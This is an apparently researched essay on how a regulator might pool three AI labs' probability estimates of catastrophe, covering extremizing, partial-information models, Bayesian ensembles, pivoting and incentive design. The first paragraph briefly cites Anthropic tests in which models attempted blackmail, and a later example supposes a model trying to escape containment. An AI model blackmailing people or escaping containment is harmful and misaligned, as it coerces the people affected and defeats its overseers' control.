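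A panel's figure is a public estimate only if it reflects all the evidence the labs share and nothing else. AI Impacts surveyed its panel in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Anthropic's tests in which models attempted blackmail came out in between, so a regulator that used the survey as its public estimate would treat those tests as private evidence at each lab and count them three times. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it sampled. This makes the survey a weaker measure of expert opinion but a better guide to what people believe without access to the labs' private evidence.

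A panel's estimate also depends on how the question is worded and who is on the panel. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven incident by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the general public. If three labs gave estimates for that event, pooling them with the public's figure as the reference point would give odds about nine times as high as pooling them with the experts' figure.

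A regulator could do better than borrow a figure by giving outsiders a file of everything that all the labs have read and asking them for the probability that this step ends in catastrophe within the agreed period. The panelists would all have the same evidence, like the crowd guessing the ox's weight, so a plain average of their answers would be appropriate. They might still start from very different priors, though, and then the average would depend on whom the regulator invited.

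### If the labs have no common prior

The derivation gave every lab the same L₀. Lichtendahl and colleagues also assume that the pooler and the experts all know the full probability model that links the evidence to the event. But people who study AI risk don't appear to have a common starting point. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap exaggerates how far apart three labs are likely to be.

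Using the worried group's 20% as the public estimate gives the labs a pooled estimate of 0.19%. Using the sceptics' lower figure of 0.12% raises it to about 99%, because a sceptic would have to conclude that labs reporting 2%, 5% and 10% had each found strong evidence of danger. A real sceptic would probably conclude instead that the labs had started from higher priors.

The labs may have no private evidence to add. Suppose all three have read the same papers, seen nothing else, and differ only in their priors. Each lab's estimate then reflects only its prior and the public evidence, so a regulator that has read the papers learns nothing about the risk from hearing all three. If the regulator nevertheless assumed a common public estimate of 4% and applied a factor of 3, it would arrive at 6.4%, and the increase would come entirely from treating differences in the labs' priors as evidence.

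A common prior isn't strictly necessary. The pooler needs to know how far each lab has moved from its own public estimate, and can then add those movements to a public estimate of the pooler's choosing:

pooled log odds = pooler's P + (lab 1's report − lab 1's P) + (lab 2's report − lab 2's P) + …

Suppose the labs that say 2%, 5% and 10% would have said 1%, 5% and 20% from the papers alone. The first lab's private evidence has doubled the odds, the second's has left them unchanged, and the third's has more than halved them. A regulator whose own estimate from the public evidence is 4% would lower it to 3.6%. This version is more demanding because each lab has to say what it would believe without its private evidence, and the regulator has to defend its own prior.

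## How much extremizing is left as the overlap grows?

A pooler who has only the labs' three numbers, and no public estimate to measure from, can still guess how much of the labs' evidence is shared. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* converts that guess into an extremizing factor. They call it the Gaussian partial information model because it assumes that the evidence follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution and that each forecaster sees only part of it.

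### A pool of evidence

Suppose a pool contains every piece of evidence that bears on the event. Each piece is tiny and counts either for the event or against it, and the event happens if the pieces for it outweigh the pieces against it. For the labs' step, the pool would contain everything that decides whether the step ends in catastrophe, including facts that nobody will learn in time. The pool's total has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the event is as likely as not before anyone looks at the evidence. A normal distribution is reasonable because a sum of many small, independent contributions is roughly normal.

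Each lab has used a proportion δ (delta) of the pool and knows only the total of that part. The overlap between two labs is λ (lambda). For simplicity, every lab has the same δ and every pair the same λ, which is sensible if the pooler can't tell the labs apart.

A lab turns its total into a probability by asking how likely the unseen evidence is to outweigh it. Suppose a lab has used a tenth of the pool and its total is −1.56. The other nine-tenths has a standard deviation of √0.9, or 0.95. For a catastrophe to happen, that unseen part must come to more than +1.56, which is 1.64 of its standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable gets that high 5% of the time, so the lab reports 5%. In general, a lab whose total is x reports

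p = Φ(x / √(1−δ))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean.

Only evidence that a lab has *used* counts towards δ and λ. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, give the example of 416 students who guessed 20 people's weights from photographs. The students all had the same photographs but could rely on different parts of them. Similarly, two labs that have read all the same papers could have an overlap below 1 if they gave weight to different findings.

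### The factor

Reversing Φ turns a probability into its *probit*, the point on a normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the distribution below it. The probit of 50% is 0, and the probits of 10%, 5% and 2% are −1.28, −1.64 and −2.05. Like log odds, probits are negative below 50%, symmetric around 50%, and unlimited in both directions. The three labs' probits average −1.66, which converts to 4.8%, close to the 4.7% from averaging log odds.

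If the pooler knows δ, multiplying a lab's probit by √(1−δ) recovers the total the lab saw. Adding up the three totals would count the shared pieces more than once, so the pooler multiplies their average by

γ = N / ((N−1)λ + 1)

where N is the number of labs. We can think of γ (gamma) as the number of entirely separate labs that the group is worth. Three labs with no overlap are worth three, and three labs with identical evidence are worth one. The reports together are then as informative as a single lab that has used a proportion δγ of the pool, which leaves less unseen evidence to overturn the conclusion. The pooled probit is therefore the average probit multiplied by

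α = γ√(1−δ) / √(1−δγ)

The table gives the results for the three labs if each has used a tenth of the pool. A given extremizing factor lowers a small risk more on the probit scale than on the log odds scale, so the last column shows the log odds factor that would move 4.8% by the same amount.

| Overlap λ | γ | Factor α on the probit scale | Pooled estimate | Equivalent factor in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
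| 0 | 3 | 3.40 | 1 in 120 million | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.54 | 0.52% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 3.7% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.8% | 1 |

Most of the extremizing disappears by the time the labs share half their evidence. The factor of 2.5 that Baron and colleagues used for their illustrative curve corresponds to an overlap of only about 0.3. At an overlap of 0.8, three labs provide as much evidence as 1.15 labs with no overlap, and adding more labs would hardly help because γ can't exceed 1/λ, which is 1.25 in this case.

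Labs that have used more of the pool need more extremizing. The next table gives α for larger values of δ.

| Overlap λ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 7.94 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

One entry is impossible because three labs can't each use half the pool without overlap. The paper puts the minimum overlap at 0.5, but the derivation in an earlier version assumes that every piece of evidence is used either by all the labs or by only one. If two labs can share evidence that the third lacks, the overlap can fall to 1/3, where the factor is about 4. At overlaps of 0.8 and above, the choice of δ makes little difference in this table.

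Even the correct extremizing factor is right only on average. Suppose δ is 0.1, λ is 0.8, and all three labs know every shared piece of evidence. Over many questions, the estimate of someone who had all three labs' evidence would be further from 50% than the labs' average, on the same side, only about 60% of the time. This is more likely when the average is already far from 50%, as it is here.

### The trouble with a prior of 50%

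Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar chose a prior of 50% because it seemed as uninformative as possible, and left other priors for later work. Under this prior, a lab with no evidence would report 50%, so any lab that reports 5% must have seen a lot of reassuring evidence.

This assumption fits the three labs badly. The lab that reported 5% in the example had a total of −1.56. The total for a tenth of the pool has a standard deviation of 0.32, so that lab's total is nearly five standard deviations below the mean. A lab that saw a tenth of the pool would report 5% or less about once in 2.5 million questions, and 95% of its reports would fall between 26% and 74%. Three labs that report 2%, 5% and 10% must therefore have seen much more than a tenth of the pool, or else they didn't start from 50%.

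An appendix to the earlier version of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows how to estimate δ and λ from the reports alone by finding the values that make those reports most likely. Reports far from 50% suggest the forecasters have a lot of evidence, and reports close together suggest they have the same evidence. For the three labs, this method gives a δ of about 0.74, a λ of about 0.95 and a factor of 1.09, so the pooled estimate is 3.5%.

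The 3.5% figure is plausible, but the reasoning behind it isn't, because it assumes each lab has already used three-quarters of everything that will decide whether an unprecedented step ends in catastrophe. It is much more plausible that the labs started from a probability below 50%. If so, the method counts their common starting point as shared evidence.

### Ensembles that allow any prior

Lichtendahl and colleagues remove the restriction. Their *Bayesian ensembles* are the pooled estimates that follow from Bayes' rule once the pooler assumes how the experts got their evidence. The pooler converts each report into the evidence behind it, takes a weighted sum of the evidence, and converts that sum back into a probability.

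One version has k interchangeable experts, and the evidence of any two of them has a correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 if their evidence is unrelated and 1 if it is identical. The weights are

weight on each expert = 1 / ((k−1)ρ + 1)

weight on the prior = 1 − k / ((k−1)ρ + 1)

With three labs and ρ = 0, each lab has a weight of 1 and the prior has a weight of −2, which matches the earlier rule of dividing by the prior odds twice. At ρ = 0.8, the weights are 0.38 for each lab and −0.15 for the prior. At ρ = 1, each lab has a weight of a third and the prior drops out, leaving a plain average. The prior's weight is negative whenever ρ is below 1, which removes the extra copies of the prior in the labs' reports.

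If the evidence is normally distributed, this is the pool model with an adjustable prior, and ρ does the job of λ:

pooled probit = (γ√(1−δ) × average probit − (γ−1) × prior's probit) / √(1−δγ)

The probit of 50% is 0, so with a prior of 50% the second term is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The next table applies the formula to the three labs, again with a δ of 0.1.

| Overlap | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
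|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 4.3% | 0.49% | 1 in 120 million |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 0.52% |
| 0.8 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.4% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The prior matters much less when the labs share most of their evidence. With no overlap, raising the prior from 1% to 10% cuts the pooled estimate from 47% to 0.49%. With an overlap of 0.8, the same change cuts it only from 6.0% to 4.2%. A regulator who thinks the overlap is at least 0.8, and that the labs started somewhere between 1% and 10%, should therefore stay close to the plain average. This is reassuring, because nobody knows the right prior. Satopää and colleagues say the decision-maker can choose it, calculate it from past outcomes, or estimate it from the forecasts. Three forecasts are too few to estimate it well, so a regulator without past outcomes would have to choose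 it.

The reports are also unremarkable under a prior of 5%. With a δ of 0.1, the three totals behind them all lie within 1.4 standard deviations of the mean. But labs with an overlap of 0.8 and so little evidence should agree more closely than these three do. A δ of about 0.43 would explain a spread from 2% to 10%. The pooled estimates for priors from 1% to 10% would then run from 6.3% to 3.9%, a range not much wider than before. The labs' disagreement might also be partly noise. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* treats disagreement beyond what differing evidence would explain as noise, and noise is no reason to extremize an average of probits.

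### When the pooled estimate should move back

Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that shared evidence can call for anti-extremizing. Their example uses the two loan experts from the previous section, who start by considering every default rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so the prior is 1/2. After seeing d defaults among n loans, an expert puts the chance of default at (d+1)/(n+2). Each expert sees two loans and reports 1/4 after no defaults, 1/2 after one and 3/4 after two.

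Suppose one expert reports 3/4 and the other 1/2, so the average is 0.625. If the experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is (3+1)/(4+2), or 0.667. This is further from the prior than the average, so the pooler should extremize.

The answer changes if the experts had one loan in common. The expert who reported 3/4 saw two defaults, so the shared loan must have defaulted. The other expert saw only one default, which must be the shared loan, so that expert's private loan did not default. Together they have seen three loans and two defaults, so the right answer is (2+1)/(3+2), or 0.6. The average is too high, and the pooler should move it back towards 1/2.

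The average gives the shared loan a weight of a quarter and each private loan an eighth, but someone with all the evidence would give each of the three loans a fifth. Because the shared loan defaulted, the average is too high. If the second expert had also reported 3/4, all three loans would have defaulted, and the right answer would be 0.8, above the average of 0.75. The average would then still need extremizing, but less than if the experts had seen four separate defaults, which would justify 0.833.

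The preprint gives the second expert's possible reports in this example as 1/4 and 1/2. This seems to be a misprint, because an expert who has seen at least one default must report 1/2 or 3/4. The preprint's formula for the pooled estimate, (4p₂+1)/5, where p₂ is the second expert's report, correctly gives 0.6 for a report of 1/2 and 0.8 for a report of 3/4.

The same could happen with the labs. If the published research alone justifies 8%, the right pooled estimate is 1.6%, as the previous section showed. The labs' average of 4.7% is much further than that from a prior of 1%, so a pooler who measures from that prior should anti-extremize.

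The average forecast can be too far from the prior even when the experts share no evidence. In another of Lichtendahl and colleagues' examples, two experts estimate the chance that a new product will make a profit in its first year. The prior is 19%, and the experts report 36% and 10% based on entirely separate evidence. Their average is 23%, but the right answer is 21%. The high forecast pulls the average of the probabilities up too far. Averaging the probits instead would give 20.6%, slightly below the right answer.

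In that example the two forecasts lie on opposite sides of the prior, which is called *bracketing*. According to *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the ensemble anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and anti-extremizing was much more common when the forecasts bracketed the base rate. A pooler can check for bracketing without knowing the overlap, but needs a prior. The three labs' reports bracket a prior of 5% but not one of 1%, because all three are above 1%.

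Sometimes the pooler can't tell from the reports what the shared evidence was. Suppose both loan experts report 1/2, and the pooler knows that they have one loan in common. If the shared loan defaulted and neither private loan did, the right answer is 0.4. If the shared loan was repaid and both private loans defaulted, it is 0.6. These cases are equally likely, so the pooler can do no better than 0.5, even though it is wrong in both.

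## Can shared and private evidence be separated by asking the labs one more question?

When both loan experts reported 1/2, the pooler could have learned whether the right answer was 0.4 or 0.6 by asking one more question. Suppose the pooler asks the first expert, who knows which loan they share, to guess the second expert's report. If that loan defaulted, the second expert will report either 1/2 or 3/4, so the best guess is 0.625. If the borrower repaid it, the second expert will report 1/4 or 1/2, so the best guess is 0.375. A guess above 1/2 means that the shared loan defaulted and the right answer is 0.4.

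*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one more question reveals the shared evidence. Each forecaster sees one number that the whole group shares and one private number, and the quantity to forecast is the sum of all the numbers. When the group is large, no rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than a negligible improvement over ignoring them. But if the pooler asks one forecaster to predict another's forecast, the answer is exactly the shared number, because the best guess about someone else's private number is zero.

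The same trick works for Satopää's interns. Each expert would predict that the other's forecast is 4, the shared intern's number. The pooler subtracts 4 from the experts' forecasts of 6 and 5 to get the private parts, 2 and 1, then adds 4, 2 and 1 to get 7.

### How pivoting works

Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (2016) proposed asking each respondent for a best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. In real groups nobody knows exactly what the others have seen, so the pooler asks everyone and averages the answers. Palley and Soll published the method, called *pivoting*, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (2019).

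Suppose the respondents are estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. They all see the same sample of flips, in which a proportion s lands heads, and each also sees a private sample, in which a proportion t lands heads. Let w be the weight that the private sample deserves, which is its share of all the flips the respondent has seen. (A prior counts as some extra shared flips.) The respondent's best estimate is

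f = (1 − w)s + wt

To guess someone else's estimate, the respondent needs to predict that person's private sample. The best prediction is the respondent's own estimate of the coin, f, so the guess is

g = (1 − w)s + wf

The guess is closer to the shared evidence than the estimate is, because the respondent's own private sample has less influence on it. Averaging over the group and subtracting gives

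average f − average g = (1 − w)(average f − s)

This gap points from the shared evidence towards the private evidence. The average of the private samples lies 1/w times the gap from the average estimate in that direction, and the shared evidence lies 1/(1 − w) times the gap from it in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose 30% of the shared flips and 60% of the private flips land heads, and each forecaster sees equal numbers of shared and private flips, so w is 1/2. The average estimate is 45%, the average guess is 37.5%, and the gap is 7.5 points. Adding twice the gap to 45% gives 60%, the private share of heads, and subtracting it gives 30%, the shared one. In a large crowd the private flips far outnumber the shared ones, so the right answer is very close to 60%.

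The pooler usually doesn't know w. Some respondents may also have no private evidence, and if only a proportion p of them do, the right step for a large crowd is 1/(pw) gaps. Palley and Soll's *minimal pivot* avoids the problem by moving just one gap, the smallest step that the formula allows:

minimal pivot = 2 × average estimate − average guess

In the example it gives 52.5%. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues that this is nearly always too timid and moves two gaps:

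neutral pivot = 3 × average estimate − 2 × average guess

Rilling proves that in a large crowd, any step of up to two gaps has an expected squared error no larger than the plain average's for any p and w, and that steps of more than two gaps don't have this guarantee. He also calculates that the neutral pivot beats the minimal one 94% of the time if all values of p and w between 0 and 1 are equally likely. That assumption expresses ignorance about the crowd, so the 94% isn't evidence about any real group.

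### Coins, basketball and school science

Palley and Soll tested the method on 72 biased coins, controlling which flips were shared and which were private. In one version everyone saw private flips, and in another only some people did. In a third, the better-informed people all saw the same extra flips, so none of them knew anything the others in that group didn't. Rilling later compared several methods on data from these experiments and on other questions, with 46 to 165 people answering each question. The table shows some of his results as typical errors (root mean squared error) in percentage points. The errors are much larger for basketball and science because he measured them against actual outcomes, which were either 0 or 100%.

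| Questions | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Knowledge-weighting | Surprising overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, only some have private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Coins, informed people all see the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| College basketball, last 16 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 43.8 |
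| School science, easiest | 31.9 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| School science, hardest | 46.0 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 44.0 |

The minimal pivot cut the error by 29% when everyone had private flips, but by only 8% when the informed people had all seen the same flips. The gains on basketball were tiny. The neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve of Rilling's data sets and came first in eight. Rilling also calculated, with hindsight, the best number of gaps to move for each data set, which was above one every time and above two in nine.

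In coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that participants' estimates and their guesses about others' estimates both drifted towards 50%, perhaps because some participants assumed that coins are fair. As a result, the minimal pivot helped most with coins that were nearly fair and least with coins that almost always landed the same way. They point out that extremizing should instead help most near 0 and 100%. Labs that put a risk between 2% and 10% are at the end of the scale where pivoting helped least.

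People can weigh shared and private evidence correctly when it is laid out for them. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, recruited 321 students, showed them ten shared and ten private flips of each coin, and paid some of them for their own accuracy. The ideal answer gives both samples equal weight, and the answers of the students paid for accuracy differed from it by 0.28 points on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The labs' task is harder because nobody has told them how many coin flips' worth of evidence a paper or an internal test provides.

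Peker's main aim was to avoid the second question altogether. He paid other students for the accuracy of a group's average, when the rest of the group were computer agents that reported only the share of heads in the shared flips. If six of the shared flips and seven of the private ones are heads, a student's own best estimate is 65, but in a group of five the student should report 85 to bring the average to 65. Students did move in this direction, by about 4.5 points in groups of five, 6.5 in groups of ten and 3.8 in groups of thirty, but most moved much less than they should have.

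In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, Palley and Satopää (2023) instead use the guesses to weight people's estimates. As Peker describes this *knowledge-weighting*, the weights depend on how accurate people's guesses about the group are. According to Rilling, if the answers contain no noise, the weighted average equals the estimate of someone who has all the evidence. In his comparison, it beat the plain average on all twelve data sets and the minimal pivot on eleven, but it never came first.

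Peker's *surprising overshoot* method returns one of the estimates people gave. The pooler counts how many guesses are above the average estimate. If 20% are, the method picks the estimate that sits 80% of the way up the list. In Rilling's comparison it came first on four data sets, including two of the three kinds of coin, but was slightly worse than the plain average for the last 16 of the basketball tournament. The method needs a long list to pick from, and with three labs it can only return 2%, 5% or 10%.

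*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020), which is also the source of Rilling's science questions, asked 459 people about 500 true-or-false statements and scored each method from 0 to 100. The minimal pivot, which uses the second question, beat the plain average by 2.4 points. The Gaussian partial information model, which estimates the overlap from the reports alone, beat it by 1.6, so the second question helped a little. The paper's own method weights each forecaster by the distance between their estimate and their guess about the others' estimates. It beat the plain average by 6.6 points after extremizing by a factor of 2.5.

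### The three labs guess one another's answers

Suppose three labs put the risk at 2%, 5% and 10%, for a plain average of 5.7%. A regulator then asks each lab what the other two will say on average. Their guesses in the next table are invented.

| Guesses by the labs at 2%, 5% and 10% | Average guess | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 4.5%, 7% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| 5%, 6.5%, 9% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
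| 7.5%, 6%, 3.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 10%, 12%, 15% | 12.3% | −1% | −7.7% |

In the first row the labs expect their rivals to be a little less worried than they are themselves, so the regulator infers that their private evidence is alarming and raises the estimate. In the second row they expect their rivals to be more worried, so the estimate falls. In the last row each lab expects its rivals to be far more worried than it is, which could happen if every lab thinks its own safety work is unusually good. The formula then gives a negative probability, which the regulator would have to round up to zero.

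The guesses in the third row are all correct. For example, the average of 5% and 10% is 7.5%. Correct guesses always have the same average as the estimates, so the gap is zero and pivoting leaves the average unchanged. Pivoting corrects the average using only the respondents' average mistake about one another. In a crowd of strangers that mistake is informative, because people who rely on shared evidence make it in a predictable direction. Labs that have published their estimates, or whose staff talk to each other, will make smaller mistakes, so the regulator will end up close to the plain average even if each lab has a lot of private evidence.

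Seeing the other labs' figures also changes each lab's own estimate. In theory this can help. *Tell Me Why* cites Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), who showed that people can combine all their evidence just by exchanging beliefs, provided that their signals are conditionally independent. In practice, forecasters may just rely on public information. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang tracked how much public information people viewed on an earnings-forecasting website. The more they viewed, the less weight they gave to their private information. Their individual forecasts improved, but the group's consensus got worse. A regulator should therefore collect the labs' answers in sealed form, on a question that none of them has answered publicly.

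#### Small groups

Rilling's guarantee holds for large crowds, and he reports that the neutral pivot struggles with about five people. Palley and Soll's model shows part of the reason. In a small group the private evidence doesn't swamp the shared evidence, so the pooler shouldn't move as far. For k respondents who all have private evidence, the right number of gaps works out as

(k − 1) / (1 + (k − 1)w)

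For three labs, the right step is always between 2/3 and 2 gaps. If the private evidence deserves half the weight (w = 1/2), the right step is exactly 1 gap, which is the minimal pivot. The neutral pivot is too large a step for three labs at any w, and it does worse than the plain average when w is above 1/2. For six labs with w at 1/2, the right step is about 1.4 gaps.

The formula assumes that the labs answer without error, and averaging over a small group removes little error. If the lab that says 10% guesses 13% instead of 7%, the minimal pivot in the first row falls from 6.5% to 4.5%, so one lab's misjudgement of its rivals can reverse the direction of the correction. Surveying dozens of researchers at each lab would give the regulator more answers, but colleagues see the same internal tests. They resemble the better-informed people who had all seen the same extra flips, and with those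 coins the minimal pivot gained only 8%.

#### Small risks

The model treats every piece of evidence as a sample from the same process, so a respondent's estimate is a weighted average of the samples. This works for coins but can fail for risks near zero. In the second row, the guesses fit shared evidence of 8% and a w of 1/2. With those values, a lab couldn't report less than 4% even if its private sample contained no catastrophes, but one lab reports 2%.

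The second question can still be useful without this model. Suppose the labs' private evidence is conditionally independent and equally informative. A lab expects a rival's estimate to be higher, on average, if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and it weights these two averages by its own estimate of the risk. Its guess of the rival's estimate is therefore a linear function of its own estimate. A lab whose private evidence has no net effect reports the public estimate and expects the others to report the same figure on average. The pooler can therefore plot the labs' guesses against their estimates and fit a line, and the point where the guess equals the estimate is the public estimate.

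The line crosses at 4% in the first row and 8% in the second. Using these crossings as the public estimates, the log-odds formula for shared evidence gives pooled estimates of 6.4% and 1.6%, while the minimal pivot gives 6.5% and 4.5%. The methods nearly agree in the first row but differ by a factor of almost three in the second, where the labs' private evidence is reassuring. The log-odds formula adds up the three labs' private evidence, while pivoting averages it. Adding is more accurate for a single event that the labs have studied in different ways, so if the regulator trusts the guesses at all, it should use them to infer the public estimate and then apply the log-odds formula. With only three points, though, a small change in one guess can move the crossing a long way.

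### Findings that two labs have in common

A single guess about the average can't reveal a confidential result that only two of the three labs know. Frongillo and colleagues studied the general case, in which every subset of the forecasters may share some evidence. They found that one well-chosen question per forecaster is enough to recover everything. With fewer questions, the share of avoidable error that the pooler can guarantee to remove is proportional to the number asked. With three labs, two questions can leave a third of that error in the worst case, and one question can leave two-thirds.

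Some simple questions would work in their model. The regulator asks lab A for its estimate. It asks lab B, which hasn't seen A's answer, how far above or below the truth it expects that answer to be. Then it asks lab C the same about A's answer after B's correction. Adding the two corrections to A's estimate counts each finding exactly once, because each finding enters through the first lab that knows it. In the example of the experts who had heard the interns, A says 6 and B says that A will be 1 too low, which gives 7.

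Lab C has the hardest job because it has to think about what B thinks about A. Frongillo and colleagues treat this kind of reasoning as a burden on the experts. The quantity being forecast in their model is also a sum of independent numbers, which is very different from the probability of a catastrophe, and the model assumes that every expert knows how all the evidence is distributed. Lab C would need a good idea of which confidential findings its rivals have. Labs that have worked together on an evaluation might know this, but labs would usually have to guess.

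### Honest answers

People have little reason to lie about a coin, and Frongillo and colleagues show how to give forecasters a reason to be honest about other things too. The pooler pays each forecaster more the closer their estimate is to the outcome, and the closer their guess about the other forecasters is to what those forecasters report. Honest answers are then the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of answers in which no forecaster could gain by changing only their own.

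The regulator can check each lab's guess about the other labs' estimates as soon as the estimates are in, but it can't reward a lab for correctly predicting a catastrophe. A lab that collects its reward only if nothing goes wrong does best by reporting a 0% risk. The labs would then be guessing what the others choose to report rather than what they believe, and an accurate guess could reflect a shared strategy as easily as shared evidence.

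Pivoting also increases the effect of a false estimate. If one of three labs wanted a lower pooled figure, perhaps for commercial reasons, it could take three points off its own estimate. That would lower the plain average by one point, the minimal pivot by two and the neutral pivot by three. The lab could also add three points to its guess about its rivals, which would lower the minimal pivot by another point and the neutral pivot by another two. Paying for accurate guesses discourages this, but the payment would have to be worth more to the lab than permission to take the step.

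## What should a pooler do when the overlap is unknown?

If the labs refuse to guess one another's estimates, or the regulator doesn't trust their guesses, the regulator has only the three estimates, a reference point, and a vague idea of how much evidence the labs share. It can average over the possible overlaps, choose the rule that performs best in the worst case, or try to infer the overlap from how far apart the estimates are. Engineers who combine sensor readings have a standard formula for a similar problem.

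### Averaging over the possible overlaps

In the basket of coins example, two forecasters both say 2/3, and the right pooled estimate is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different ones. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* points out that the two reports fit both cases equally well, so the pooler has to make an assumption. That assumption can be a probability, such as a 50% chance that the forecasters watched the same flip.

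Both forecasters say 2/3 only if both saw heads. If they watched one flip, the chance of this is 3/4, because the two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does so half the time. If they watched separate flips, the fair coin lands heads twice only a quarter of the time, so the chance is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 5/8. The odds that they watched the same flip therefore rise from 1 to 1 to 3/4 to 5/8, which is 6 to 5, and the probability is 6/11. The pooled estimate weights the two answers accordingly:

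pooled estimate = (6/11 × 2/3) + (5/11 × 4/5) = 4/11 + 4/11 = 8/11, or about 73%

The probability of a shared flip rose from 1/2 to 6/11 because agreement is evidence of overlap. Forecasters who watch the same flip always agree, while those who watch different flips agree only three-quarters of the time. The increase is small because the forecasters can only report 0 or 2/3 and often agree by chance. Two labs that both reported 3.7% would be much less likely to have agreed by chance.

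Averaging over the possible overlaps has a larger effect in a bigger group. Suppose ten forecasters all say 2/3, and the pooler thinks it equally likely beforehand that all ten watched one flip or that each watched a different one. If the pooler knew they had watched ten different flips, the right answer would be 99.9%. Because the pooler doesn't know, it is only 80%, and adding more forecasters who agree can't raise it above that.

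The same thing limits how low a pooled risk estimate can go. Suppose the regulator measures from 50%, as the usual formula does, and gives even odds to two possibilities after seeing the labs' reports. If the labs' evidence is entirely separate, the pooled estimate is 0.012%. If their evidence is practically identical and they differ only through error, it is 4.7%. The regulator's estimate should be the average, 2.4%. If it instead averaged the two extremizing factors, 3 and 1, it would use a factor of 2 and get 0.24%, which is ten times too low. To reach the 0.05% that a factor of 2.5 gives, it would have to be more than 99% sure that the evidence was separate.

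If the reference point is 1%, separate evidence gives 54%, and averaging that with 4.7% gives 29%. Even a small chance that the highest estimate is right can raise the average a lot. This seems right for a decision about a catastrophe, but it also means that a regulator with a poor reference point can't correct its estimate by averaging over the possible overlaps.

### Preparing for the worst case

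A pooler may not want to assign probabilities to the overlap. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) treat pooling as a game against an adversary. The pooler chooses a rule, and then the adversary chooses the *information structure*: what each expert might see, how likely each combination is, and what each combination implies about the answer. The pooler knows the prior and hears the experts' estimates, but never learns the structure.

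A rule's score is its improvement over reporting the prior, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the evidence would achieve. If the prior has an average squared error of 10, the full-information answer has 2 and the pooled estimate has 6, the rule scores one half. A rule that does worse than the prior gets a negative score.

#### Evidence that works only in combination

Without some restriction on how the experts' evidence is related, no pooling rule can guarantee an estimate close to what their combined evidence supports. Suppose two experts each privately see the flip of a different fair coin, and the question is whether the two flips landed differently. Neither flip is informative alone, so both experts say 50%, although together they know the answer for certain. A pooler who sees only their estimates can't do better than 50%.

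The labs' evidence could also be complementary. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model tries to escape and the containment fails. These events are independent and each has a 20% probability, so the prior is 4%. One lab discovers that the model will try to escape, and another discovers that the containment will fail. Both raise their estimates to 20%, but anyone who knew both facts would say 100%. Neyman and Roughgarden's method for two experts gives a pooled estimate of 25%.

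A condition called *projective substitutes* excludes such cases. It concerns how well one group of experts can predict what another group would conclude from all its evidence. The condition holds if, for any two groups, announcing one more expert's evidence to both never makes the first group's predictions worse on average. The coin example violates this condition because the first expert can initially predict perfectly that the second will say 50%. Once both know the first expert's flip, the second knows the answer, but the first does not and can no longer predict what the second will say.

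The condition means roughly that evidence has diminishing returns. The labs' evidence probably meets it when they run similar tests of the same danger, but may not when they study different steps in a chain of events that must all happen.

#### The guarantees

The next table shows the share of the possible improvement that each of three methods is guaranteed to achieve under this condition. The last column gives the factor by which the pooler multiplies the average's distance from the prior.

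| Experts | Pick one at random | Plain average | Average, extremized from the prior | Extremizing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

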